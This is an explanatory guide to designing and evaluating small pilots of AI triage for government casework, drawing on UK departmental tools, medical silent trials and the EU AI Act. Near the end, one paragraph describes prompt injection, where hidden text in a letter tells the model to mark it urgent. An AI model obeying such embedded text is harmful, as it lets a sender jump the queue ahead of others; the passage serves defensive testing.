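# Small pilots of AI for government casework triage: design, specialist checking and evaluation

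## What casework triage is and what a pilot can test

Casework is the part of government that deals with people's individual matters, such as complaints about a service, permit applications, letters to a minister and responses to a consultation. Each of these is a submission, and an official has to read it before anything else can happen. Triage means sorting submissions by subject, urgency or responsible team before anyone decides on them.

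Sorting correspondence by hand is slow, and people get it wrong fairly often. The UK's Department for Transport was receiving 70,000 pieces of correspondence a year when it began experimenting with automatic sorting, according to PublicTechnology's *Department for Transport develops AI tool for handling correspondence* (2018). In *AI Appeals Processor*, Beskorovainyi (2026) measured the manual process at an agency that handles Russian-language letters from citizens. Staff needed 15 to 30 minutes per letter, depending on length. Individual operators classified each letter as a complaint, application or proposal, and 67% of their choices matched labels that a panel of three experts had checked and corrected.

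A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, here usually a language model, that an office adapts to a task with instructions and examples. It can summarize a submission and suggest where it belongs. Each office has to find out for itself whether the output is good enough, and the cautious way to do that is a contained pilot, a small, short trial where no case moves without human involvement.

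### One email through an office

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), the UK's foreign ministry, runs a triage tool on a correspondence mailbox that has received about 30,540 emails a month since March 2024. It published the details in a December 2025 transparency record, *Correspondence Triage*. A member of the public might email the mailbox to ask about UK policy towards the EU, for example.

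The email first passes through the usual spam and firewall filters. Trained models then pick out the sender's name and address, the minister the email is meant for and any places it mentions. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, follows written instructions to classify the email as one to forward to another department, one to answer with a standard reply, or one to log as a case. Further prompts assign a theme and sub-theme and classify the sender's request. The tool also generates a summary. Software then enters the details in the case management system and matches the case to a drafting team.

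Each category the model suggests is a proposal until a person accepts or changes it. At the FCDO, the team member who takes on the email can overwrite any of them. That person should be a specialist, meaning an official who knows the casework well enough to judge which category is right. Officials then draft the reply, sign it off and send it. The tool may point them to an earlier response for a repeat enquiry, but it doesn't write replies. A sender who is unhappy with the answer has the same right to a review or an appeal as before the tool was introduced.

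Of the six stages (receipt, summary, category, routing, decision, appeal), a foundation model acts in summary, category and routing, and does some data entry at receipt. For a pilot, it is safer for staff to confirm the model's proposals before they take effect than to correct them afterwards. The FCDO's tool logs the case and staff correct it later, so a wrong proposal can leave an email with the wrong team until somebody notices. In the system that Beskorovainyi describes, an operator has to confirm the type and destination before a letter is sent on.

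Sorting a case and deciding it are less separate than this sequence suggests. The FCDO tells the public that it doesn't reply to suggestions or comments without a policy question, to messages in a foreign language or to abusive ones. One of the prompts in its triage tool proposes whether an email needs a response at all. Putting an email in the no-response group also decides its outcome. The ministry reports an accuracy of 0.9 for that prompt in acceptance testing, or about one wrong answer in ten. Microsoft, whose platform hosts the models, also filters content. When the filter blocks an email as offensive or too sensitive, the tool files it as offensive so that a person can look at it. A harrowing account of abuse could plausibly be filed in the same category as insults.

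FCDO Services' *Complaints policy* defines a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction that requires a response, but excludes dissatisfaction with a decision that carries a right of appeal. A model that labels an appeal as a complaint may send someone to a process that can't give them what they want.

Errors matter even more when triage sorts cases by urgency. The Department for Work and Pensions runs an algorithm on the messages that welfare claimants send through their online accounts. According to the department's description, quoted in PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), the tool predicts from the words in a message whether it may indicate a risk of harm. Missing such a message is more serious than sending a parking query to the wrong desk. CDDO's *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model* (2026), a guide to governing AI in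 UK public services, makes a similar distinction. It places low-stakes summarising in the lowest of its four risk tiers, and benefits triage and case prioritisation in the third, marked "high".

### Keyword rules, trained classifiers and foundation models

Offices sorted text by machine well before language models. The simplest method is a keyword rule, such as sending any message that contains "passport" to the passport team. A keyword rule is predictable and easy to explain, but it misses messages that say "travel document" instead. Testers check a rule by working through its conditions. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework from the UK government's community of software testers, gives the example of a benefit for people with income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000. The tester tries someone who meets both conditions, someone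 who fails one, someone who fails both, and someone who earns exactly £20,000. These cases cover most of what could go wrong with the rule itself.

A trained classifier doesn't follow written rules but derives statistical ones from past cases that people have labelled. The Department for Transport's 2018 prototype used this method to sort parliamentary questions by the team that had to draft the answer, and the department reported 90% accuracy. The main burden is labelling. Beskorovainyi had 10,000 labelled letters and used 7,000 for training, 1,500 to tune the process and 1,500 for the final test. The two best classifiers reached 78% and 82%. If the office splits a category in two, somebody has to relabel old letters and retrain the classifier. A classifier can pick the wrong label, but it can't make up a fact because it can only return one of its labels.

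With a foundation model, an office writes the categories into the instructions in ordinary language and can change them in an afternoon. Consult, a tool for sorting responses to government consultations, works this way. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explains in its record of *Consult* that the team used GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, without additional training. The team had first tried BERTopic, an older technique for finding topics in text. Officials often found its topics hard to understand, and they couldn't easily impose their own, assign several topics to one response or supply the context of the consultation. Consult's prompts let them do all of this, and the model gives a reason for each assignment.

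This saving in labelled data applies only to building the tool. Testing a foundation model still requires cases that specialists have categorised, just as testing a classifier does.

The larger difference is that a foundation model generates text. This allows it to write summaries, but it also introduces a new kind of error, usually called hallucination. If someone complains that a payment came three weeks late, the summary might add that the late payment led to an eviction, because it does in many similar texts. The sentence is fluent, and the specialist has no reason to doubt it unless they open the original. The reasons that accompany a category also deserve some suspicion, since they are generated text too, and DSIT itself calls the decision-making of such models opaque.

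One way to limit the problem is to stop the model from writing free text. The FCDO also receives about 100,000 written enquiries a year from British nationals abroad. Apolitical's *Consular digital triage* describes a tool in which a language model matches each enquiry to a reply that officials have already written and approved. The model may choose the wrong reply, but it can't invent a rule about, for example, lost passports. Proposed categories are protected in the same way if the software rejects any that aren't on the office's list. Summaries are free text and don't have this protection, which is one reason to test them separately.

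None of this means that the newer method sorts more accurately. Beskorovainyi cites earlier research in which smaller models trained for one task were often competitive with large language models, though he compared neither kind of large model himself. The FCDO reports that its new GPT-4.1 prompt classifies about 0.6 of emails correctly, against about 0.34 for the model it replaced, but the same record also lists what appears to be that older model at 0.73, without explanation. The older model was trained on 454 emails, each cut down to the passage that indicated its category. If the 0.73 came from similar excerpts, that could explain the much lower score on whole emails, but this is a guess because the ministry doesn't say which emails it used for either figure.

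An official also learns very little from general test scores about whether a model can process administrative requests. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a study of language models for government use in Dutch, gives the example of a model that scores 88% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The office needs a test on its own submissions, and there are three ways to run one.

### A run on past cases

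The cheapest test is to run the model on submissions from closed cases and compare the categories it proposes with what specialists say they should have been.

DSIT tested Consult against two policy advisers who had worked on an earlier consultation. Each adviser reviewed 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague's answers were treated as correct. On themes, the model agreed with the senior colleague 62% of the time, while the advisers did so 70% to 73% of the time. The advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time. It is useful to know how the model compares with people, and how often people disagree, before anyone builds anything.

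A test like this puts nobody's case at risk, and the office can repeat it with every change to the instructions, so it's the right place to discard bad ideas. One weakness is that the old labels may be wrong. If routine staff get the type right 67% of the time, as in Beskorovainyi's agency, an office that scores the model against their original labels will sometimes mark it down for a correct answer. This is why DSIT asked for fresh judgements. The other weakness is that past cases may differ from those that arrive next month.

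### A run alongside live work

In a silent run, the model processes new submissions as they come in, while staff handle them as usual without seeing its output. The office later compares that output with the staff's decisions. The method is best known from medicine, and *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) gives "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" as other names used there.

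*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows clearly why it is worth testing a model silently on new cases. The study's model estimated from ultrasound images whether a child's kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On held-out past images it scored an AUROC of 0.90, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. When the model ran silently on new patients for five months, the score fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. At its working threshold, it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

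The team suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Correcting for both moved the score to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and once the team converted them the score rose to 0.85. After retraining, the score reached 0.91 in a second silent run.

A language model reading letters won't fail in quite the way the ultrasound model did, but it could also fail for a mundane reason that no amount of testing on the archive would expose. A complaints office could easily have an archive of tidy typed text and a live inbox full of phone photographs of letters, forwarded chains and attachments. A silent run tests the model on the live inbox. It also shows how long the model takes, how often information is missing, and whether some groups of people get worse results.

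It is also easier to get permission for. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team at first hid its tool's output from clinicians. Because nothing changed for patients, hospital governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation.

But the value of a silent run depends on how well its output is checked. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 such evaluations and found no formal guidelines for conducting them. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer reported checking the output against what clinicians on site had established to be true. In a government office, the comparison takes little extra work because staff already categorise every submission without seeing the model's proposals, although specialists still have to settle the disagreements.

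### A live pilot

A silent run can't show how staff use the tool's proposals, because they don't see them. Finding that out takes a live pilot, in which staff see the output and work with it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a medical review, says this stage is for finding out whether the tool is usable, how often people override it, whether they rely on it too much and how it affects the rest of the workflow.

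Handling time is an obvious measure for a pilot. In Beskorovainyi's agency, it fell from an average of 22.5 minutes per letter to 10.25 once operators had a suggestion to confirm. The model took under two seconds of that, and nearly all the rest was a person reading and checking. When the agency simulated 100 requests at once, handling time rose to 18.6 minutes because requests queued for the five reviewers. These figures are descriptive, with no record of how many letters they cover, and Beskorovainyi led development of the commercial product. The bottleneck at review is still believable, and a silent run would not have revealed it.

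Live pilots measure accuracy badly. In a check of the same agency's live system, operators judged more than 95% of its categories correct, compared with 78% in the earlier test. Beskorovainyi warns against comparing the two figures. By then the model had been retrained several times, the letters were different, and the operators could see the system's choices. Seeing a suggestion pulls the reader's judgement towards it, an effect known as anchoring. The same caution applies to Consult's first use, on a Scottish Government consultation. DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) reports "nearly identical results" after expert review, but that phrase doesn't make clear how independently the experts judged.

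An office would normally run the three tests in this order, because each exposes the public to slightly more risk than the one before. Names for the phases vary. In the CDDO model, a "pilot" is an early phase for finding out whether the idea is worth pursuing and what the risks are, and a trial with a few real users is already a "managed beta". Whatever the phases are called, passing one doesn't provide the evidence needed for the next.

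### An invented complaints office

The following office is invented, and its numbers are round ones chosen to make later arithmetic easy to follow.

A complaints office receives 4,000 submissions in eight weeks. Specialists read each one and assign it to one of ten categories by subject. They also mark a submission as urgent if somebody could come to harm if it waited its turn. Urgent submissions can fall into any category, and there are 80 of them, or 2% of the total.

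The office wants to know whether a foundation model could summarise each submission, propose its category and flag it if it is urgent, with a specialist checking the results. It has an archive of closed cases, a working manual process it can keep running, and limited specialist hours for checking.

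## Choosing a low-risk task and limiting the pilot

Summarising and sorting seem like the safest jobs an office could hand to a model, since neither one decides a case. Whether they really are safe depends on what happens to the output. Before choosing a task, an office can ask four questions about it:

1. Can staff reverse an error before it does any harm?
2. Does a person still read the original submission?
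3. Does the output change a case's place in the queue?
4. If the model misses something, who pays for it?

An official can correct a wrong category in seconds by changing a database field, but only after someone notices the mistake. Suppose a tenant writes on Monday that bailiffs are coming on Friday, and the model puts the letter under general housing queries, which wait two weeks. The bailiffs will already have come by the time an official opens the letter and corrects the label. The office needs to know how long a wrong label usually goes unnoticed and how long the people who write to it can safely wait.

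Reading the original letter protects against summaries that leave things out. Suppose a woman writes a three-page complaint about a rude phone call and mentions on the second page that she has been skipping insulin since her payments stopped. The summary might cover only the call and her request for an apology. Everything in it would be true, so a specialist would have to read the letter to discover the omission. Summaries save much less time if specialists also read every letter in full, but a first pilot should accept that because nobody in the office knows yet how often the summaries omit something important.

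Sorting by subject can unintentionally change how long people wait. If the payments team answers within two days and the policy team takes three weeks, a wrong category can delay a reply by nearly three weeks. Sorting by urgency deliberately moves some cases ahead, which makes others wait longer. If the model flagged 800 of the invented complaints office's submissions as urgent, including all 80 that were, specialists would find nine ordinary complaints for every urgent one, and flagged cases would soon wait about as long as any others.

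Many sorting errors only waste a few minutes of the office's time. When the model misses a threat of self-harm, the harm falls on the person who wrote the message, who is unlikely to complain because they don't know that the model should have flagged it. An office that relies on complaints to find errors will therefore hear mostly about the less serious ones.

Summarising and sorting are low-risk for the complaints office only under certain conditions. The model could reasonably start by proposing one of ten subjects for each submission, if a specialist reads the submission and confirms the category before the case is passed on. Summaries are also reasonable if the specialist reads them alongside the original, though summaries of asylum interviews, which the UK Home Office has tried, would be a poor place to start. The urgency flag is not low-risk, but the office could still include it if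 the flag can only bring a case forward and staff read unflagged submissions as soon as they would have without the model. The second condition is hard to maintain because a busy team will tend to leave unflagged submissions until later.

### Live mail and old mail

The FCDO correspondence tool does well on some of these questions and badly on others. Staff can in principle reverse its errors by overwriting them, but there may be a great many. If the reported accuracy of about 0.6 for classifying emails held across all the mailbox's traffic, staff would have to correct about 12,000 classifications each month. Another component identifies the minister the sender is writing to. About 95% of the names it gives are right, but it misses about a quarter of those it should find.

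The ministry states that staff review every email after triage, and that people check all the information before a reply goes out. An email marked as needing no reply never gets the second check, and the ministry doesn't say how soon anyone looks at it. The tool also affects the queue. The ministry lists faster identification of high-priority and high-risk mail among the tool's benefits, and it chose the design partly because it could absorb a surge of email during a crisis, when a missed message would matter most.

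This isn't a contained pilot, because every email to the address passes through the tool. It does have several safeguards that a pilot should copy. Staff are trained before they use the tool, a project team monitors its performance, and staff can return to manual work if the tool goes offline. Weekly automated tests alert the supplier, CEOX Services, to errors in the data-entry process, but the process can run without errors and still enter the wrong category. The ministry counts it as a benefit that staff no longer have to correct human data-entry mistakes. The main risk it lists is that the automation will save a wrong name or email address.

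The Government Digital Service's *How we used AI to help government manage its email backlog* (2026) describes a project on old mail that nobody is waiting for. Records specialists in UK departments have to decide which messages to keep or delete and which are sensitive, in mailboxes that can hold hundreds of thousands of items. In Project Kestrel, a tool called Cuckoo groups emails by content so that a specialist can review similar ones together. The team tested Cuckoo in a controlled environment, using realistic invented emails rather than real ones. It built a generator called Tiger Heron, which uses language models to write them.

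Kestrel looks much safer than the Foreign Office's tool because nobody's case depends on the order in which someone reads fifteen-year-old email. But deleting a record is very hard to reverse. If a specialist sampled a few messages from a group and then deleted the whole group, they could destroy a misplaced email that was the only evidence that an official had promised somebody a payment. The grouping is low-risk as long as specialists look through the groups before deleting anything.

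Invented email also limits what the team can learn. The Government Digital Service gives no accuracy figures for Cuckoo, and even good figures would only show that it can group text written by a language model. Real mailboxes are full of half-finished replies, scanned attachments and private jokes, which a generator may not reproduce. For a complaints office, synthetic submissions are most useful for early tests, in which staff can check that the logs work or try to break the instructions before anyone approves the use of real letters.

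### What the law counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends for it. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and the list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). These uses include evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits, prioritising emergency calls, and helping to examine asylum applications and related complaints. Sorting complaints about parking or bin collections isn't on the list.

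Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision, and meets at least one of four conditions (European Commission, *Article 6*). Two of the conditions fit triage fairly well, namely that the system performs a narrow procedural task or that it does preparatory work for an assessment. The other two cover improving work that a person has finished and detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions. Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, gives classifying incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the law firm Freshfields lists a very similar example in its summary of the Commission's draft.

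Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that the Commission wants the conditions for this exception read narrowly, so triage may not qualify. Even if it meets them, a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, behaviour or finances. Sorting a letter by subject probably isn't profiling, but estimating from the letter whether its writer is at risk of harm could well be.

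The European Commission treats linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences an individual decision, so dividing the work among several models doesn't avoid the high-risk label. If one model sorts benefit claims, another summarises them and a third recommends an outcome, all three count as a single high-risk system. The sorting model could stay exempt only if it were separable from the other two and its output didn't affect how officials examine each claim.

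A provider can't take an eligibility tool off the high-risk list just by adding a human reviewer. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) stresses that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption. The Commission reasons that a person checking the output doesn't change what the system is for. However, the way people are involved can help to show that a task is only preparatory.

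The European Commission warns that an office may take on the legal duties of a provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk. A department might do this by writing a prompt that sorts benefit claims by likely eligibility.

All of this guidance comes from a draft that the European Commission published in May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. Even the final version won't be binding. The high-risk duties haven't started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system intended for public authorities that is already running when the duties begin has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly after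 they begin. The regulation left Article 6(3) unchanged. A provider that relies on the exception will still have to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, though the form is now shorter.

EU law classifies an AI system's risk by its purpose, so a tool that assesses fifty people's eligibility for benefits in a pilot is in the same class as a national system. Providers can test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them into service, provided they follow a written testing plan. The United States is more lenient towards small trials. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum safeguards for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. An agency can run a pilot without meeting all of them if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief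 AI officer keeps track of it. This makes it easier to learn from a trial, but although a small pilot harms fewer people, the harm to each can be just as serious.

The FCDO record follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common template that UK departments use for public records of their tools. Publishing a record does not mean a tool has been approved, and departments can leave gaps. For example, the ministry reports an accuracy of about 0.74 for its older theme classifier but no figure for the GPT-4.1 prompt now used for the same task.

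### What the public told the Department for Transport

An office can't learn from legal classification what the people who write to it would accept. The Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023) is one of the few studies in which researchers asked them. In the summer of 2023, the researchers ran three workshops in London, Newport and Glasgow with 71 members of the public. They also interviewed ten people who had written to government or answered a consultation, and nine representatives of transport organisations.

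Participants were consistently more comfortable with AI for analysing consultation responses than for dealing with correspondence. They expected a computer to be good at analysing large amounts of text, and nobody who answers a consultation expects a personal reply. They objected to AI in correspondence mainly because they felt it couldn't respond with empathy to someone in distress. However, the department had asked them about drafting replies. A tool that only sorts letters is closer to the analysis they accepted, so this finding shouldn't count as public opposition to triage. One participant in Glasgow did object to routing because AI would send an issue to a team instead of a specific person.

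Most participants wanted a person to oversee the output, but they weren't confident this would work. Some expected civil servants to trust the AI too much and stop checking properly, or to lose the skill to check at all. A minority replied that careless checking probably happens already. When the researchers showed them three possible labels for a reply, most preferred the one that disclosed AI assistance and said a human had fully checked the text. An office that uses such a label has to make sure someone fully checks every reply that carries it.

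The transport organisations choose their words carefully when they respond to a consultation, and some worried that AI would disregard an important point if only one respondent made it. Several also doubted that faster analysis would help much, because in their experience the delay comes from ministers deciding what to do about the results.

The study is small and dates from 2023, when many participants were seeing ChatGPT for the first time, so attitudes may have changed. Its practical suggestions are still useful. Participants wanted the department to start small, compare the AI's output with human work on the same material, and keep complex or emotional cases away from it. If the office uses the model to identify complex cases, it relies on the same judgement the pilot is meant to test. Simple rules are safer, such as excluding anything from a solicitor, anything about a child, and any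 case already under appeal.

### Setting the limits

The number of submissions in the pilot should depend on how many the specialists can check, since the model can process far more than they can. The complaints office receives 500 submissions a week. If each takes ten minutes to read and check, which is roughly what operators needed in the agency that Beskorovainyi studied, checking them all would take about 83 hours a week, or more than two full-time jobs. An office with less time for checking should put fewer submissions through the model and choose them at random, because staff may well pick the easy ones.

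A fixed end date, eight weeks in this case, means somebody has to decide whether the pilot continues. Without one, a pilot tends to become permanent because nobody switches it off. The office should also keep the same model and instructions throughout, or at least record the date of every change. Some changes may be outside its control, as Microsoft releases fixes and improvements to the platform behind the FCDO tool every week.

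Running the pilot in one unit keeps the categories consistent and makes it clear who is responsible. The results apply only to that unit, so a licensing team with different letters and categories would need its own test.

Software permissions, as well as policy, should enforce the ban on automatic action. The model's account shouldn't be able to send, close, delete or reassign anything, and each proposal should stay in a separate field until a specialist confirms it. Marking a case "no reply needed" is also an action, as the Foreign Office's tool illustrates, so it needs the same confirmation. The software shouldn't accept proposals automatically after a few days without a response, because that would bypass the specialist's check.

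The usual process can serve as a fallback only if staff can still run it. Staff who have spent six weeks only confirming the model's proposals may be slow to categorise submissions from scratch if the model stops working. Handling some submissions without the model throughout the pilot keeps them in practice and also provides a useful comparison with the model-assisted work.

The office should complete a data protection impact assessment before any real letter reaches the model. The office needs to know where the text goes, who can read it, how long each company keeps it and whether anyone can use it for training. The FCDO lists names, postal addresses and email addresses as the personal data its tool retrieves, but people who write to government also mention illnesses, debts and relatives, and the model receives that text too. At the ministry, outside contractors can see personal data only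 while fixing faults, and they must have security clearance and use the ministry's own devices.

The log should record the original text, the version of the model and its instructions, the proposal, and what the specialist changed and when. Without it, nobody can work out whether an error came from the model or from the person checking. Privacy rules can limit how long the log is kept. The Foreign Office's tool deletes its data after 60 days. If the complaints office did the same, the first submissions of an eight-week pilot would be deleted four days after the pilot ended, probably before anyone had finished the evaluation. The office should agree a longer period for the log before the pilot starts and justify it in the impact assessment.

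Some letters may contain hidden instructions to the model, such as a line in white text on a white background telling it to mark the letter as urgent. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives the office's instructions and the sender's letter as one stream of text. The team behind the Foreign Office's separate consular enquiry service, also known as Correspondence Triage, avoided generated replies partly for this reason, as Cavanaugh reports in *UK bets big on AI-driven diplomatic services*. Restricting the model to a fixed list of categories prevents most of the damage, but "urgent" is one of those categories, so a sender could still jump the queue and delay everyone else. The office can convert attachments to plain text and show the specialist exactly what the model received. It should also test the system on letters with hidden instructions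 before the pilot starts.

Finally, the office should write down its stopping rules and success thresholds before seeing any results. For the complaints office, a sensible rule would be to pause the same day if a case moves without a specialist's confirmation, or if an urgent submission waits longer than it would have under the old process. A named person should be able to pause the pilot without asking permission. A success threshold needs a measure, a minimum value and a description of which cases count and who judges them. For categories, a natural minimum is for the model to agree with a senior specialist at least as often as another specialist does. Setting the threshold at 80% after seeing a score of 81% would not test the model. Meeting the threshold would justify considering the same task for longer, but harder tasks need separate evidence. The office should also agree in advance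 what it will do if the results are unclear, which is quite likely for urgent cases when there are only 80 of them.

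## How the model summarises a submission and proposes categories

A foundation model can't sort a letter from the text alone. The office also has to supply an instruction, a list of categories and a format for the answer, and these take most of the effort in setting up a pilot. Suppose the invented complaints office receives this letter:

> I paid £45 for a parking permit for my mum's carer on 3 March and it still hasn't come. I have rung four times. Yesterday the man on the phone told me to stop wasting his time. The carer has had two fines and says she won't come after Friday if it isn't sorted.

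### From letter to proposal

Before the text reaches the model, software can remove the sender's name, address and case number, which the model doesn't need for sorting. According to its *AI Public Disclosure Statement*, Transport for London does this with consultation responses and also removes anything else that could identify the writer. Removing every identifying detail is hard to guarantee with free text. The letter about the permit names nobody, but a neighbour might well recognise the family. Redaction can also remove something important, such as the name of the official in a complaint about staff, so a placeholder like "[staff member]" is better than a gap. The specialist should still see the original. For Consult, DSIT only reformats responses and leaves their wording unchanged, which is easier to justify for answers to a policy question than for letters about illness and debt.

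The instruction sets out the model's task and some background. An earlier step adds details of the consultation's aims to the short consultation question, and Consult then inserts each batch of text into a template. A complaint doesn't answer a question, so the office would instead explain what it does, which words it uses in a special sense and which matters it can't deal with.

The category list needs definitions as well as names. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested four small language models on IT help desk requests, with eight categories that included "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project". The prompts named the categories but did not define them. Even with three examples of each category, the best model chose the right category for 47.7% of 1,000 tickets, while a small classifier trained on 33,486 labelled tickets was right for 87.9%.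 These results show how badly a model can guess what an organisation means by its labels, but they are weak evidence of what a larger model with proper definitions could do.

A useful definition covers what belongs in the category and what to do when two categories overlap. For "Delay", the complaints office might write: "We have not done something by the date we promised or published. If the complaint is mainly about how a member of staff behaved, choose Staff conduct." The model may still not follow the definition. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites recent work in which models departed from written definitions while their answers still looked plausible. Examples help to settle borderline cases but can have side effects. In Gupta's test, they improved the scores of three models but lowered the fourth's by 12.3 percentage points. That model often began with a chatty sentence and reached its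 length limit before giving an answer.

An office also has to decide how many categories a submission can have. Consult can assign any number of themes to a response, including none, because a consultation team wants to count every argument. The complaints office needs one category per letter, since each letter goes to one team. It could still ask the model to list other subjects the letter mentions, for the specialist's information.

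Finally, the answer has to come back in a fixed structure so that software can check it. For the letter about the permit, the specialist might see this:

| Field | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Summary | The writer paid £45 on 3 March for a carer's parking permit, which has not arrived. She has phoned four times and reports that a member of staff was rude. The carer has had two fines and may stop coming after Friday. |
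| Category | Delay |
| Also mentions | Staff conduct |
| Urgent | No |
| Reason | The main complaint is that a permit the writer paid for has not arrived. |
| Source passage | "it still hasn't come" |

The summary is accurate and the category is reasonable, but the model probably should have flagged the letter as urgent, because the mother could come to harm without a carer. The model didn't flag it, even though it included in the summary that the carer may stop coming after Friday.

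The source passage makes the specialist's check quicker. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested models on public comments to a US government department and asked for a short quotation with each label. Software can catch invented quotations by checking that the quoted words appear in the letter, but the specialist has to judge whether those words support the category. Reviewers found that the Department for Transport's tool sometimes assigned a related theme without enough direct evidence in the response, and a quotation would help with this fault.

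The pilot's log should also include the redacted text the model received and any answers the software rejected. If the office deletes the rejected answers, the model will look more reliable than it was.

### Drawing up the list and getting it approved

The complaints office already has ten categories, but a consultation team usually has none because it doesn't know what people will write. Both UK systems for analysing consultations therefore first draw up a list of themes from the responses, then assign themes to each response once officials have approved the list.

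Consult first labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It uses those labels to sort the responses into batches, and a model lists the topics in each batch. Further prompts merge topics that overlap and reword them so that they don't take a side. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, DSIT gives "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper" as possible topics. An optional step reduces the list to a set number of themes.

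*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe et al., 2025) describes how Scottish Government officials approved the themes for a consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. For each question, an official read Consult's proposed themes, the longer list from before the final merging, and three example responses per theme. The officials found three examples too few, so the team raised the number to ten. The officials discussed changes as a group, an engineer updated the themes, and they repeated this until everyone agreed. For example, they split a theme covering all protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into a separate theme for each.

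The officials found this exhausting. Each round was as hard as the one before, and they believed the themes had to be perfect because nobody could edit them after sign-off. After checking how Consult assigned the themes, they thought they should have changed fewer. An office can avoid some of this effort by trying the draft list on a small sample of submissions before approving it, as the team behind Consult also suggests.

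The Incubator for AI is still testing the tool on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The PyPI download page for the underlying software, *ThemeFinder*, advises against critical uses for now.

The other system is the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), which the Department for Transport developed with the Alan Turing Institute, a UK research institute for data science and AI. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how it works. Models from Google's Gemini family process the same responses several times, in a different random order each time, because a model's results can depend on where a response falls in a long text. Each pass produces its own themes, and further prompts merge them into one list. CAT records a comment explaining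 why it created or merged each theme, so reviewers can trace a final theme back to the earlier ones.

CAT also produces a separate list of rare themes that matter for policy. This partly addresses the transport organisations' worry that AI would ignore a point made by a single respondent.

Reviewers then read a random sample of responses and compare them with CAT's list. They can remove, reword, merge, split or add themes. A calculator estimates how many responses they should read. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each appearing in at least 5% of responses, the estimate is about 120, which gives roughly 95% confidence that every theme turns up at least once. Users reported spending an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses. They had particular trouble deciding how general a theme should be, for instance whether to have one theme on accessible travel or separate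 ones for each mode of transport.

Reading a random sample is the better way to find a missing category. The Scottish officials saw examples of themes Consult had already found, so a theme it had missed altogether was unlikely to appear in them. Even an office with a long-established list of categories should have specialists read some recent letters without the list, because people may now be complaining about something that didn't exist when the list was written.

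### The majority vote

Once officials have approved the themes, CAT uses several models to check each response for each theme. It assigns a theme only if most of the models detect it. The Department for Transport found that this improved the results, especially the ranking of themes by how often they appeared.

A vote helps most when the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if all three make the same errors, it is still right only 80% of the time. Models from one family probably share many errors, so the gain in practice is likely to be smaller than 10 percentage points. Using models from several companies might make the errors more varied, but a complaints office would then have to send people's letters to each company.

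### Themes that CAT missed

The Department for Transport tested how well CAT lists themes, using 11 questions for which people had already listed them. Without human help, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes people had listed, or 75%. The share ranged from 57% to 85% across questions. These figures are averages over five runs, because CAT's output varies from run to run. They are also approximate, because another language model decided whether two themes matched, and it made mistakes.

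About half of the themes that CAT proposed matched nothing on the human lists. Some may have been real themes that people had missed or thought unimportant, and others may have been invented. The department didn't distinguish between the two. An office would benefit from discovering real categories it had missed, but invented ones would waste the time of everyone who checks them.

The department concluded that using language models for every step worked better than combining them with older methods that cluster similar text, but its published figures don't clearly support this. One of the combined methods found 81% of the human themes, and 77% of the themes it proposed matched human ones. Both figures are better than CAT's, but they come from early development and may not cover the same questions.

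In live use, CAT's first list contained 90% of the 480 main themes that reviewers finally approved. The reviewers had started from that list, so the figure partly reflects how much of it they left unchanged. They added no themes in two of the consultations, one about ports and the other about driving tests. This result is more convincing for ports, where there was an average of 34 responses per question, few enough for officials to read them all. The driving test consultation had around 25,600 responses per question, and reviewers read only a sample.

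If a category is missing from the list, the model will misclassify every submission that belongs in it. If 3% of the complaints office's letters were about lost personal data and the list had no category for it, all 120 would go in the wrong category, however good the model was. The usual accuracy test might not reveal the problem, because specialists working from the same list would also have to put those letters in the wrong category.

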